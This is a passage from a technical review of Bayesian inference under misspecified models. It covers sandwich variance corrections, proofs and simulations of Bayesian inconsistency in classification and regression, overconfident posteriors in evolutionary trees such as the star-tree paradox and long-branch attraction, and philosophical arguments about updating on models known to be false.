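In the variance-4 example, each covariance is (yᵢ − ȳ)/n, and the sum of their squares is again about 4/n. The method needs no derivatives or second run of the sampler, but it needs each observation's log likelihood at every draw. This simple form assumes independent observations and gives a standard error, not a new posterior.

In 2010, Adam Szpiro, Kenneth Rice and Thomas Lumley proposed a Bayesian sandwich for linear regression. It starts with a flexible model, in which the average outcome and its spread can take any value at each value of the predictors. For each population drawn from the posterior, the analyst computes the straight line that fits it best. In large samples, the variance of these lines' slopes matches the sandwich estimate. The method needs no correction afterwards because it is ordinary Bayesian updating on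 a broader model, and the line only summarizes each population. However, the flexible model takes more data and computation to fit.

Bochkina describes a simpler related method, the loss-likelihood bootstrap. It gives the observations random weights, finds the parameter value with the lowest weighted loss, and repeats this many times. It also produces the sandwich variance for independent data, but how best to include a given prior is still an open question.

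Raising the likelihood to a power is simpler than any of these, but Jewson notes that a single learning rate cannot in general correct every parameter. All the methods that estimate J also depend on how well the data determine it. In small samples the estimate is noisy, and sandwich intervals often still have less than their nominal coverage.

### Normal approximations in hierarchical models

In some applications the center of the posterior is correct by design, and only the width may be wrong. Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart (2023), in *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models*, study hierarchical models in which an unobserved random function passes through a physical process that depends on θ, and instruments record the result with noise. In cosmology, for example, the function may describe the early universe and θ may include its expansion rate. Computing the exact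 likelihood usually takes too much computing time, so researchers often replace it with a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance.

Koers and colleagues prove that the posterior from this approximation still concentrates on the true θ at the usual rate of 1/√n. This happens because the expected log loss of a normal model depends on the data only through their mean and covariance, and the approximation has the correct mean and covariance at the true θ. The result requires that the mean and covariance vary smoothly with θ and differ between any two values of θ, and that the observations have bounded fourth moments.

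The width can still be wrong in either direction. J also depends on the data's third and fourth moments, which measure skewness and tail weight, and a normal approximation may not match those. Koers and colleagues studied the problem because published estimates of the universe's expansion rate have error bars that don't overlap, and it matters whether the models or chance explain the disagreement.

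### Intervals around the wrong quantity

Correcting the width is useful only if the least-wrong value is worth estimating. The statistician David Freedman doubted that it usually is, in a 2006 article reprinted as *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2009). He argued that if the model is nearly right, the ordinary standard errors are nearly right too, so the sandwich changes little. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may correct the variance, but the formula ignores bias, and the parameters are "likely to be meaningless", except perhaps as descriptive statistics.

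Suppose an analyst fits a normal model to incomes and uses its center to estimate the median income. If the logarithm of income is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the mean is 1.65 times the median. In large samples, a sandwich interval covers the mean at about the stated rate. As the data accumulate, the interval narrows around the mean, so its coverage of the median falls to zero. The blog for the statistical software Stata describes a similar case. Robust standard errors for a misspecified model of yes-or-no outcomes gave correct coverage for the least-wrong parameter, but the estimates did not converge on the effects of interest.

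The same interval would have answered a question about mean income. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, note that for exponential families, a large group of standard models that includes the normal and Poisson distributions, the model's mean at its least-wrong parameter value is the true mean. Freedman's objection is much weaker when the target is such a mean, but the coverage problem remains.

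Linear trends can also be meaningful, but they need more care. Andreas Buja and colleagues propose treating a regression slope as the slope of the line that best fits the population, whether or not the true relationship is straight. The slope then depends on which values of the predictor are common. For the curve 1 + 2x − 0.5x², the best line has a slope of 2 if x is spread evenly from −2 to 2, but a slope of 1 if x is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each slope correctly summarizes the curve over its own range, but not over the other.

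Some statisticians would rather improve the model than correct its standard errors. *A debate about robust standard errors* (2017), a post on the Columbia statistics blog, favors modeling clustering and unequal variances directly where they matter to the question. This can correct the interval's target as well as its width. Jewson agrees that a better model would remove many of these problems, but warns against giving up a simple model's interpretability.

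## Cases where the posterior does not settle on the best available model

Correcting a posterior's width helps only if the posterior is concentrated around the least-wrong value. It usually is when the model class is small, but with a very large class the posterior can put nearly all its weight on candidates that are clearly worse than another member of the class, sometimes no matter how much data the analyst collects.

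### A good classifier against an endless list of bad ones

The clearest proof concerns classification, which means predicting a yes-or-no label from an object's features. *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, conference paper 2004, expanded 2007) constructs a problem that Bayesian classification never solves.

In one version of the problem, the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each object has infinitely many yes-or-no features, and each candidate classifier uses a single feature as its prediction. One good classifier is wrong on 20% of objects, and all the others are bad classifiers that are wrong on 30%. On 40% of objects, the easy ones, every bad classifier is right. On the other 60%, each bad classifier is right with probability 1/2, independently of the others.

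To apply Bayes' rule, the analyst turns each classifier into a probability model by assuming that it errs at an unknown rate θ, the same for every object. A classifier with k mistakes on n objects has the likelihood θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The class is misspecified because no candidate lets the error rate differ between easy and hard objects. The prior can give the good classifier any probability below 1, such as one half. The bad classifiers share the rest, and the weight of the jth one on the list falls only slightly faster than 1/j.

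About 0.6n of the n objects are hard. A particular bad classifier gets all of them right with probability 2^(−0.6n), so among roughly the first 2^(0.6n) bad classifiers, at least one probably has a perfect record. Its prior weight is about 2^(−0.6n), and its likelihood is close to 1 when θ is near zero. The good classifier has made mistakes on about 20% of the objects, so even with the best θ its likelihood is only about 2^(−0.72n). The 0.72 is the entropy, in bits, of an error rate μ of 20%:

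H(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ)

Ignoring smaller factors, the odds favoring the lucky classifier over the good one are therefore 2^(0.12n). After 1,000 objects they are about 2¹²² to 1. The lucky classifier still misclassifies 30% of new objects, and its lead disappears as its mistakes accumulate. By then, another bad classifier further down the list has classified every object correctly.

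The same argument works for other error rates. If the best classifier errs at rate μ, Grünwald and Langford show that Bayesian classification can stay at any error rate between μ and H(μ)/2, with a probability that approaches one as the sample grows. The gap between the Bayesian and best error rates can be widest when μ is 20%, where the Bayesian rate can be almost 36%. They also prove that the long-run average Bayesian error can't exceed H(μ). When μ is 5%, H(μ)/2 is about 14% and H(μ) is about 29%.

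The full posterior averages over many lucky classifiers instead of picking one. To cover this case, the proof uses bad classifiers that are very slightly worse than coin tosses on hard objects, so a vote among them doesn't help.

The data contain enough information to find the good classifier. A simple rule does so by choosing the classifier c with the smallest value of

(share of mistakes so far) + √[(ln(1/P(c)) + ln n) / 2n]

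where P(c) is the prior weight. After 1,000 objects, the lucky classifier scores about 0.46 and the good one about 0.26, so the rule picks the good one.

The construction depends on the prior. If the weights fall like 1/kᵈ with d above 1, the proof covers only error rates below H(μ)/(2d), so it shows failure only when the best classifier is quite accurate. Grünwald and Langford also concede that Bayesians rarely convert yes-or-no classifiers in this way. For decision trees, for example, they usually allow a different error rate in each branch, which avoids the misspecification but requires a much larger class of models.

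### Regression with noise-free points

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a similar failure in simulations of ordinary linear regression. Each data point starts with the toss of a fair coin. On heads, the outcome y and all the predictors are exactly zero. On tails, the predictors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and

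y = 0.1(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + noise

where the noise is normal with variance 1/20.

The analyst compares 51 models, which use the first 0, 1, 2, ..., 50 predictors. In every model, the noise has the same variance everywhere. The prior gives more weight to small models, although a uniform prior gave indistinguishable results. The best available model uses four predictors, with the correct coefficients and a variance of 1/40, the average of zero and 1/20. It gives the correct average outcome for every value of the predictors, so its only error is in the noise.

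The posterior did not find the best candidate model at moderate sample sizes. In 30 simulated runs, it favored models with too many predictors and underestimated its prediction errors. In a longer first version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) report that the squared prediction error, averaged over sample sizes up to 100, was about three times that of the best candidate. When every point had noise with variance 1/40, ordinary Bayes chose the right number of predictors and estimated its accuracy well.

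Doubling the maximum number of predictors to 100 made no visible difference when the noise was equal, but it delayed recovery until the sample was much larger when the data included the noise-free points.

A version with a single predictor x shows the problem more clearly. The candidates are polynomials up to degree 50, and the true curve is flat at zero. About half of the points lie exactly at (0, 0), and the others have x between −1 and 1 and y normally distributed around zero. After 100 points, the average curve under the posterior still swings away from zero. If the analyst discards the points at (0, 0), even though they lie exactly on the true curve, and uses only the 50 or so noisy ones, the fit is very good. De Heide, Grünwald and van Ommen, in *Bayesian Inconsistency under Model Misspecification*, show the same overfitting with waves in place of polynomials.

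A single model with all 50 predictors also predicted badly and recovered slowly, so the failure does not depend on model comparison. It is also not limited to Bayesian methods, because standard non-Bayesian criteria, including cross-validation, had severe problems too when Grünwald and van Ommen used them to choose the number of predictors. Giving the data less weight, with a learning rate chosen by their SafeBayes method, removed most of the excess error.

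### Why a mixture of bad candidates can win

Both failures happen because Bayes' rule scores a model by the forecasts of its candidates combined. The probability of the data under a model M splits into one-step-ahead forecasts:

−log p(y₁, …, yₙ | M) = Σ −log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, M)

Each term on the right is the log loss of M's posterior predictive distribution. A low total means that this mixture of candidates has forecast well, but every candidate in it may forecast badly.

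Such a gap can arise only if the class is not convex. A class is convex if every mixture of its members is also a member, in which case no mixture can be better than the best member. The two-coin class is not convex, because an even mixture of 0.4 and 0.6 is a fair coin, which is outside the class and may be better than both.

In the classification problem, the bad classifiers are all right on easy objects, so their mixture has almost no log loss there. On hard objects they split about evenly, which gives a log loss of one bit each time. The mixture's average log loss is therefore about 0.6 bits per object, compared with 0.72 for the good classifier and 0.88 for a single bad classifier with a 30% error rate. The values of 0.6 and 0.72 bits also determined the odds given earlier. The mixture has the lowest log loss because its forecasts distinguish easy objects from hard ones, which no single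 candidate's forecasts do. But its classifications of hard objects are no better than guesses, and it gets 30% of all objects wrong.

In the polynomial example, the mixture behaves as if the noise varied with x. The flexible curves all pass close to (0, 0), and because they follow the noisy points closely, they leave little variation for the noise term to explain. The mixture's forecast is therefore narrow at x = 0, where half the data lie. Elsewhere the curves differ, so the forecast is wider. Grünwald and van Ommen found that the mixture improves log loss at zero by more than it worsens it elsewhere. Squared error doesn't benefit from this because it depends only on the average curve, which is wrong.

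The mixture's lead over the best candidate is called hypercompression, because a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. If the model and prior were right, the probability that the mixture would beat a candidate drawn from the prior by K nats or more would be at most e^(−K). In one simulated run, the lead was more than 30 nats after about 90 observations, for which the bound is less than one in ten trillion. With real data the best candidate is unknown, so an analyst can't measure this lead directly.

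Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the posterior is used for. In 1998 the statistician Andrew Barron published a bound on how much worse the posterior predictive distribution can do than the best candidate in log loss, on average over time. The bound holds even if every candidate is false. Ordinary Bayes is therefore safe for compressing data, but it can badly mislead someone who wants the regression line or needs to know which predictors matter. McLatchie and colleagues designed a posterior to find the best mixture of the candidates.

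Adding all the mixtures to the class would make it convex but create other problems. In regression, the noise could then follow any mixture of normal distributions, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical. In classification, Grünwald and Langford warn that the posterior might then settle on a mixture that is closest to the truth in KL divergence but still classifies worse than the best original candidate.

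### How this fits with Berk's theorem

These examples break the conditions of Berk's theorem or satisfy them too late. The theorem requires the law of large numbers to hold for all candidates at once. In the classification problem it never does, because at every sample size some bad classifier far down the list has made no errors. If the list were finite, every bad classifier would eventually make errors, and the posterior would settle on the good one.

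The regression class with at most 50 predictors does meet the conditions of a theorem that Pierpaolo De Blasi and Stephen Walker published in 2013. The theorem guarantees that the posterior eventually concentrates if a finite number of arbitrarily small neighborhoods can cover the class. In the run described above, the posterior shifted sharply toward better candidates at about 100 observations. Because the theorem only describes the limit, it gives little assurance to a researcher who has 80 observations and 50 predictors.

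If the number of predictors has no upper limit, no finite cover exists and the guarantee no longer applies. Recovery took longer with 100 predictors than with 50, so Grünwald and van Ommen expect that the posterior would never recover without a limit. They have no proof, and a simulation can't include infinitely many models. If one of the smaller models is true, existing theorems show that adding infinitely many larger ones does not cause this failure.

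### Diaconis and Freedman's examples

A posterior can also miss the truth even when the class of models contains it. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman published well-known examples in 1986. Their classes are infinite-dimensional, and their priors put so little weight on distributions close to the truth that the posterior may never concentrate there, even though the data favor those distributions more and more strongly.

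These examples have a different cause. According to the supplementary material of Grünwald and van Ommen's 2017 paper, changing the learning rate doesn't help, but a better prior does, and many common priors already give enough weight to the right region. In the classification problem, by contrast, the posterior can fail to concentrate on the good classifier even when that classifier starts with 99% of the prior probability. If the classifier's probability model were true, any positive prior weight would be enough for the posterior to concentrate on it.

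According to the supplement, when the data are independent, the posterior fails to concentrate on the least-wrong candidate only if the prior puts too little weight near that candidate or a mixture of candidates forecasts about as well or better. A mild form of the mixture problem can occur even when one of the candidates is the true distribution. The forecasts then converge to the true distribution, but the posterior stays spread over other candidates, so its credible sets are meaningless.

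### Would an analyst notice?

A critic can reply that no competent analyst would fit the regression model in this example. A plot would show half of the data at a single point, and a routine check would show that the noise varies. Giving those points their own noise level would remove the misspecification, and a mixture of models could then no longer predict better than the best single model.

Grünwald and van Ommen accept that most people who looked at the data would choose another model. They answer that the same kind of flaw may occur in real data where it is harder to see, for instance when the noise depends on a combination of many predictors. They add that people often knowingly keep a wrong model because it contains a good predictor. For example, some language models assume that each word depends only on the previous three. This assumption is plainly false but useful, and replacing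 such a model after every failed check would defeat its purpose.

How often this happens in practice is unclear. Grünwald and van Ommen wrote in 2014 that they did not know. When they added a little noise to the easy points, the failure persisted but shrank, which suggests that realistic cases would be milder. In 2017, they cited work by Rianne de Heide in which SafeBayes predicted substantially better than ordinary Bayes on several real datasets.

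That evidence is suggestive, but a lower learning rate can help for other reasons. In one of the 2014 simulations the model was correct, and SafeBayes still had the smaller prediction error, because the prior put most of its probability on coefficients much larger than the true ones. Better predictions on real data could therefore come from correcting a poor prior. To show that a mixture of bad candidates was responsible, a study would also have to find a lower log loss for the posterior predictive distribution than for the best single candidate.

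## False certainty about evolutionary trees

Evolutionary trees are probably the best-documented case of overconfident posteriors. In 1996, Rannala and Yang published the first Bayesian analysis of a tree, which compared five species of great apes at 739 sites in their mitochondrial DNA. The best tree made biological sense, but its posterior probability was 0.9999, which Yang and Zhu later called "uncomfortably high". Since then, analyses of longer sequences have produced posteriors of 100% so often that biologists commonly report a posterior only when it is below 100%.

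### Posterior probability and bootstrap support

A tree shows how species descend from common ancestors, and an ancestor with all its descendants forms a clade. The length of a branch is the expected number of changes per site in the genetic sequence along that branch. A substitution model gives the probabilities of these changes. In the simplest one, the Jukes–Cantor model, every change from one nucleotide to another is equally likely. The tree, its branch lengths and the substitution model together determine the likelihood of the sequences. A Bayesian analysis averages this likelihood over the branch lengths to get a posterior probability for each tree. The posterior probability of a clade is the sum of the posterior probabilities of all trees that contain it.

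The main alternative is bootstrap support. The analyst draws sites at random from the original sequences, with replacement, to make a new dataset of the same length, and finds the best tree for it, often by maximum likelihood. The analyst repeats this hundreds of times, and the support for a clade is the share of the resulting trees that contain it.

Posteriors are usually higher than bootstrap support. Mar, Harlow and Ragan (2005), in *Bayesian and maximum likelihood phylogenetic analyses of protein sequence data*, compared the two on 21 sets of real protein sequences and found that posteriors reached 100% where bootstrap support was about 80%. The comparison does not show which measure is wrong, because nobody knows the true trees. According to the review *Phylogenetic Analyses* (2008), bootstrap support is itself too high or too low depending on how one interprets it.

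Contradictory results from the same genes are stronger evidence of false certainty. Yang (2008), in *Empirical evaluation of a prior for Bayesian phylogenetic inference*, analyzed 12 mitochondrial genes from five baleen whales. Under three models of DNA change, one tree had posteriors of 93%, 98% and 100%. Under a model of the proteins that these genes encode, a different tree had a posterior of 100%. At least one of these trees is wrong. Bootstrap support for the two trees was between 34% and 78%.

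### The star-tree paradox

Researchers built a tree of mammals from 22 genes and found that 11 of its 27 internal branches had strong support from the posterior but not from the bootstrap. They concluded that the bootstrap might be too cautious. In *Overcredibility of molecular phylogenies obtained by Bayesian phylogenetics*, Suzuki, Glazko and Nei (2002) tested whether the posterior was too confident instead. Four species can be divided into two pairs in three ways, each giving a different tree. Suzuki and colleagues simulated 5,000 sites from each tree and joined them, so the combined data favored none of the three. In 21 of 50 runs, one tree still had a posterior probability of at least 95%. Maximum likelihood bootstrap support never reached that level.

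The substitution model in this test was correct, but the analysis wrongly assumed that all sites shared one tree. Suzuki and colleagues also simulated data from a star tree, in which all lineages split at once and there is no internal branch. The analysis considered only the three resolved trees, which pair up the species, and one of them reached a posterior probability of 95% in 31 of 50 runs. This result became known as the star-tree paradox. However, the analysis also used a wrong substitution model, so it was unclear whether that or the omission of the star tree was responsible.

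In *Polytomies and Bayesian Phylogenetic Inference*, Lewis, Holder and Holsinger (2005) repeated the test with the correct substitution model. In two of 25 datasets with 100,000 sites, a resolved tree had a posterior above 95%, and in one of these it was 99%. Lewis and colleagues compared this to testing whether a fair coin favors heads or tails when the analyst allows any bias but rules out a fair coin. If 475 of 1,000 tosses are heads, the estimated probability of heads is close to one half, yet the posterior probability of a bias toward tails is about 94%. With many tosses, this posterior is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Similarly, every resolved tree approaches the star tree as its internal branch shrinks, so chance decides which resolved tree fits best.

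Yang and Rannala reported the same phenomenon in 2005, but numerical problems kept them from working out what happens with very long sequences. In 2006, Kolaczkowski and Thornton argued that the false support disappears. They analyzed idealized data in which every site pattern had exactly its expected frequency, and found equal posteriors for the three trees. Such data are like a run of fair coin tosses with exactly half heads. They also warned that ideal data do not show what happens in large datasets with random error.

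Steel and Matsen (2007), in *The Bayesian 'star paradox' persists for long finite sequences*, settled the question for three species by proving that, for any level below 100%, the probability that a given resolved tree's posterior exceeds that level does not go to zero as the sequences get longer. The proof uses characters with two possible states, so at each site either all three species match or one differs from the other two. Under a star tree, each species is equally likely to be the one that differs. Under a resolved tree, the pattern in which the two closest relatives match is more common than the other two.

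For any number c above 1, Steel and Matsen consider datasets in which one of the three patterns exceeds an equal share by at least 2c√n sites and each of the others falls short by at least c√n. Deviations of this size are ordinary random variation, so the probability of such a dataset stays above some positive number however large n is. In these datasets, the odds on the favored tree against each of the others are at least 6c² times a positive constant. A large enough c pushes the favored tree's posterior above any chosen level below 100%. A larger c also makes such datasets rarer, and the theorem does not give their probability.

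The theorem assumes that the three trees have equal prior probabilities and that their branch lengths have the same continuous prior density, which is positive everywhere. *Priors for the Bayesian Star Paradox* (Falconnet, 2009) extends the theorem to some discontinuous priors.

### Why long branches attract false support

False support can favor one resolved tree over the others. Edward Susko showed in 2008 that when a star tree has two long and two short branches, the posterior tends to favor the tree that pairs the long ones. In *Bayesian Long Branch Attraction Bias and Corrections* (2015), he simulated datasets of 1,000 sites from a star tree whose long branches were 20 times as long as the short ones. The tree that paired the long branches had a posterior probability above 80% in about 40% of datasets. This was only slightly less common with 25,000 sites, even though the substitution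 model was correct.

The bias comes from averaging over branch lengths. The data show clearly that the two species on short branches are similar. A tree that separates them puts the internal branch on the path between them, so this branch must be short to fit the data. In a tree that pairs them, the internal branch is not on that path, so a wider range of lengths fits well. The average likelihood is therefore higher for a tree that pairs them, even if both trees fit equally well at their best branch lengths.

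Kolaczkowski and Thornton (2009) found the same bias in *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics*. In their simulations of a star tree, Bayesian analysis chose the tree that paired the long branches in more than 70% of datasets of moderate length, while maximum likelihood chose each resolved tree equally often. Unlike in Susko's simulations, the bias grew with sequence length.

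The bias matters less when the true tree has a clear internal branch. Mar and colleagues simulated proteins from resolved trees with two long branches, and errors first appeared when the long branches were 20 times as long as the others.

### When all the trees are about equally wrong

Yang and Zhu asked how the posterior behaves in large datasets when two candidate models are equally good, including when both are wrong. They distinguish three kinds of behavior:

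- **Good:** The posterior settles on a sensible value between 0 and 1. This happens when the models are identical or overlap. For a fair coin, a model that allows heads probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 ends up with a posterior of 5/6 against one that allows any value.
- **Bad:** The posterior varies unpredictably between datasets. This happens when the models make the same predictions at their best-fitting parameter values, as with the coin biased toward heads or tails.
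- **Ugly:** The posterior is close to 0 in half of all datasets and close to 1 in the other half. This happens when the models are equally wrong and make different predictions even at their best, as in the two-coin example, where the log odds follow a random walk.

A wrong model can also make false certainty more common. Suppose a fair balance has measurement errors with variance 1, and an analyst compares two models, one in which the balance reads too high and one in which it reads too low. If both models assume the correct variance, one of them gets a posterior probability above 99% in about 2% of large datasets. If both assume a variance of 1/9, this happens in about 44% of them.

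Yang and Zhu then simulated a star tree for four species, with some sites changing faster than others, and analyzed the data with the Jukes–Cantor model, using one rate for all sites. With unlimited data, each resolved tree fits best with an internal branch of about 0.010 changes per site, although the true length is zero. This is probably because fast sites produce more coincidental matches between species than the model predicts, and an internal branch can account for some of them. Each tree accounts for different matches, so the three trees are equally wrong but make different predictions. One tree had a posterior above 99% in 8% of datasets with the shortest sequences and 97% of those with the longest.

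In real data, the true tree is usually a little less wrong than the others. Yang and Zhu imitated this by adding an internal branch of 0.002 to the star tree and kept the faulty substitution model. They simulated 1,000 datasets at each length:

| Number of sites | True tree has posterior below 1% | A wrong tree has posterior above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
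| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

With long enough sequences, the analysis favors the true tree, but errors are most common when the sequences are about as long as the whale data, which have 10,605 sites. These percentages may not apply to real studies, because the Jukes–Cantor model is very simple and biologists now have much better ones, although none is exactly right.

### Telling the causes apart

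False support can come from leaving out the star tree, from the prior on branch lengths, or from a wrong substitution model. When the substitution model is correct and the true tree is resolved, posteriors can instead be too low. Suzuki and colleagues describe a simulation based on a tree of 23 snake species in which posteriors tended to be too low and bootstrap support was clearly too low.

Leaving out the star tree matters most when lineages split at almost the same time. *Fine-Scale Phylogenetic Discordance across the House Mouse Genome* (2009) tested for this in 14,081 stretches of mouse DNA, most of which supported one tree with a posterior of at least 90%. The length of the internal branch was statistically indistinguishable from zero in only 247 of the 14,081. A missing star tree is therefore unlikely to explain most of the high posteriors. The test doesn't rule out a wrong substitution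 model, however, because such a model can fit a positive internal branch to data from a star tree.

Several causes can act together. The microsporidian *Encephalitozoon cuniculi*, a single-celled parasite, belongs with the fungi, but its sequence for one protein has changed so much that analyses tend to place it near the long branch leading to the archaea. Kolaczkowski and Thornton found that both Bayesian and maximum likelihood methods misplaced it under a simple substitution model, but Bayesian support for the wrong placement was much stronger. A model that let branch lengths differ between sites corrected the maximum likelihood placement but not the Bayesian one. In simulations based on this tree, the branch lengths alone produced weak Bayesian support for the wrong placement, and an overly simple model made that support much stronger.

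Another proposed cause is that neighboring sites evolve together, so the data contain less information than the model assumes. Yang and Zhu doubt this is the main cause, because the problem should be worse in genes than in noncoding DNA, yet noncoding DNA gives more extreme posteriors. But this comparison is weak evidence against the idea, because noncoding DNA also changes faster and so can carry more information per site.

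### Do the remedies work?

Lewis and colleagues proposed a polytomy prior, which gives some probability to trees with unresolved splits. In its simplest version, with four species, the star tree and the three resolved trees each get a probability of one quarter. They tried several versions on green algae, where five branches had posteriors above 93% but bootstrap support below 72%. Two posteriors fell from about 95% to 7% or less. One stayed at 100%, and the other two stayed above 80% except under the prior that most strongly favored unresolved trees.

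This prior corrects the omission of the star tree but not a bad substitution model, as Lewis and colleagues acknowledge. In Yang and Zhu's simulation with varying rates, the star tree would eventually lose support to the resolved trees, even though it is true, because their spurious internal branch improves their fit under the faulty model. The prior leaves the bias toward pairing long branches in place, since, as Susko notes, it doesn't change the relative support among resolved trees. He also warns that very spread-out priors on branch lengths can give unresolved trees too much support.

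Yang and Zhu object that unresolved trees may be biologically implausible, but they may be plausible in some groups. *Generalizing Bayesian phylogenetics to infer shared evolutionary events* (2022) analyzed two genera of Philippine geckos with a model that allowed both unresolved splits and separate splits that happened at the same time. Trees with neither feature had a total posterior probability below 0.003% in each genus, though this doesn't show how much unresolved splits contributed.

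When the true tree is a star and the substitution model is correct, a polytomy prior removes the star-tree paradox rather than just reducing its effects, because it puts the true tree among the candidates. The prior does not help when the substitution model is wrong, because the true distribution is still missing from the candidates.

Yang and Rannala suggested a prior under which the average length of internal branches shrinks as the dataset grows. It should shrink faster than 1/√n, so that random variation cannot separate the resolved trees when the star tree is true, but more slowly than 1/n, so that enough data can still reveal a real branch. On the whale data, with an average of 0.1 × n^(−2/3), the posteriors of 93%, 98% and 100% fell to 69%, 19% and 37%. But under another model, which works with groups of three nucleotides, the posteriors of two trees moved from 49% and 51% to 5% and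 95%. The prior is also hard to interpret as a belief, since the number of sites someone sequences has no effect on how evolution happened.

Susko's corrections target the long-branch bias. One calculates each tree's posterior from the original data and again with the data duplicated, divides the second by the first, and rescales the results to sum to one. Duplicating the data gives the fit more weight but leaves the bias factor unchanged, so the division removes the bias. In simulations with four and five species, this worked well but slightly overcorrected. With 1,000 sites and branches of very unequal length, it found the true tree less than 40% of the time when the long branches belonged together. A second correction changes the prior probabilities of the trees to offset the bias. It worked well with 25,000 sites but left much of the bias with 1,000. Susko tested both corrections only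 with the correct substitution model.

Bootstrap support is more cautious in many of these tests but is not reliably calibrated either. In the fair-coin example, it is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in large samples, so it can still strongly favor one wrong candidate. *The structure of deviations from maximum parsimony for densely-sampled data* (2025) simulated sequences from closely related lineages and found that both a standard Bayesian program and a fast bootstrap method overestimated support for clades. As an alternative, statisticians have tried averaging posteriors over bootstrap datasets of whale sequences.

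### Checking dated trees

Some analyses also estimate when lineages split, using fossils, ancient texts or other evidence of age. King (2026), in *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods*, tested BEAST 2, a program that does this, on vocabulary from Indo-European languages and on horsefly genes. In each case, he drew 100 sets of parameters and dates from the posterior, simulated a new dataset from each, and reran the analysis on the real and simulated data together. In both cases, the values used in the simulations looked like random draws from the new posteriors, as they should if the program computes posteriors correctly.

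The calibration test checks the calculation but not the model. To check the part of the model that describes how lineages split and die out, King simulated trees from it and compared them with those in the posterior. For the languages, the two sets of trees differed slightly in total branch length and in how many known languages were direct ancestors of others. For the horseflies, they differed in the relative lengths of internal and outer branches. Both models were therefore misspecified in ways the calibration test did not detect.

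Adding data did not make the dates falsely precise. King kept the shape of each tree fixed, and adding a simulated dataset hardly reduced the uncertainty in the estimated ages. The estimated age of the Indo-European family stayed at about 8,000 years, even when the added data came from trees as young as 6,000 years or as old as 13,000. Sequence or vocabulary data alone cannot separate the rate of change from the time elapsed, so the uncertainty about the dates depends heavily on the prior.

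## Whether Bayesian updating is justified on a model known to be false

Linguists who compare family trees of languages know that no tree is exactly right, because languages split gradually and keep borrowing words from each other afterwards. Yet a Bayesian analysis may give one of these trees a posterior probability of 99%. The philosopher Olav Vassend explains in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018) why it is hard to say what that number means. The probability of a hypothesis is normally the probability that it is true. If an analyst knows that every candidate is false, the axioms of probability require a probability of zero for each one. Bayes' rule can't raise a zero, so the analysis could never favor one candidate over another.

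### What the coherence arguments establish

The usual arguments for Bayes' rule apply to people who believe their model, whether or not it is true. If someone plans to revise their beliefs by any rule other than Bayes', a bookmaker who knows the plan can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that the person considers fair one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. Leonard Savage argued from preferences in 1954. Someone whose preferences satisfy his axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility under some probability distribution, and if they also stick to their plans once the data arrive, they update by Bayes' rule. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalization*, prove that under certain conditions Bayes' rule is the only updating rule that maximizes the expected accuracy of a person's beliefs, as calculated from their own initial probabilities.

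An analyst might think the coin is fair but quote odds from the two-coin model. After 54 heads in 100 tosses, the model's price for a ticket that pays $1 on heads is 59 cents. The model's odds are coherent, so no bookmaker can use them to guarantee the analyst a loss. But the analyst believes the ticket is worth 50 cents, and so expects to lose 9 cents on each one bought at the model's price. Under Savage's argument, this analyst should bet using their own belief of one half, not the model's posterior.

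### The probability of being the best candidate

One could reply that 99% is the probability that a candidate is the best of the set. The statistician Stephen Walker proposed in 2013 that the prior should describe beliefs about which parameter value is closest to the truth. Vassend objects that "0.6 is the closer candidate" doesn't determine the probability of the data. In KL divergence, the 0.6 coin is closer than the 0.4 coin whenever the true probability of heads is above one half, so the true probability could be 0.51 or 0.99. Getting 54 heads in 100 tosses is far more likely if it is 0.51 than if it is 0.99. The prior and the likelihood are then about different statements, so Bayes' rule can't combine them.

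An analyst who has beliefs about the true coin can calculate the probability that a candidate is the closest to it. Suppose they initially consider every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. After 54 heads in 100 tosses, the probability that 0.6 is the closer candidate is 79%, while its posterior probability in the two-coin model is 96%. After 515 heads in 1,000 tosses, the probability that it is closer is 83%, while its two-coin posterior is more than 99.999%. For this analyst, the ordinary posterior is clearly not the probability of being closest. But the calculation requires a larger model class that contains the truth, and an analyst who had one would have little reason to use the two-coin model.

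Vassend's own proposal keeps the probability attached to the candidate but reinterprets it as the plausibility that the candidate is the closest to the truth, by whatever measure of closeness suits the purpose. Since some candidate is normally the closest, the axioms no longer force every probability to zero. Niiniluoto (2021) replies that the basic intuition is right but the technical details need correction. Reinterpreting the probability doesn't change the arithmetic, however, which still gives 96% for the coin. Vassend suggests that the new meaning may sometimes justify a different measure of evidence, or even a different updating rule.

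In *A Verisimilitude Framework for Inductive Inference, With an Application to Phylogenetics* (2018), he gives a reason to replace the likelihood. An engineer designing a structure wants a straight line that predicts a storm's highest wind speed from its lowest air pressure, and knows the true relationship is curved. The structure must survive the worst case, so the best line is the one with the smallest maximum error. With normal noise, though, the likelihood favors the line with the smallest average squared error. For the earlier curve 1 + 2x − 0.5x², with x spread evenly from −2 to 2, that line is 1/3 + 2x, which is off by up to 4/3. The line 2x is never off by more than 1, but as data accumulate, the likelihood favors 1/3 + 2x over it more and more strongly.

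The prior would also depend on the purpose. If the engineer knows that wind speed changes slowly with pressure, very steep lines can't have the smallest maximum error and should get a prior probability of zero. Someone who only needed a line that crosses the true curve somewhere would favor steep lines. Bayesians usually keep goals out of probabilities and put them in a separate utility function, but this interpretation makes that separation impossible.

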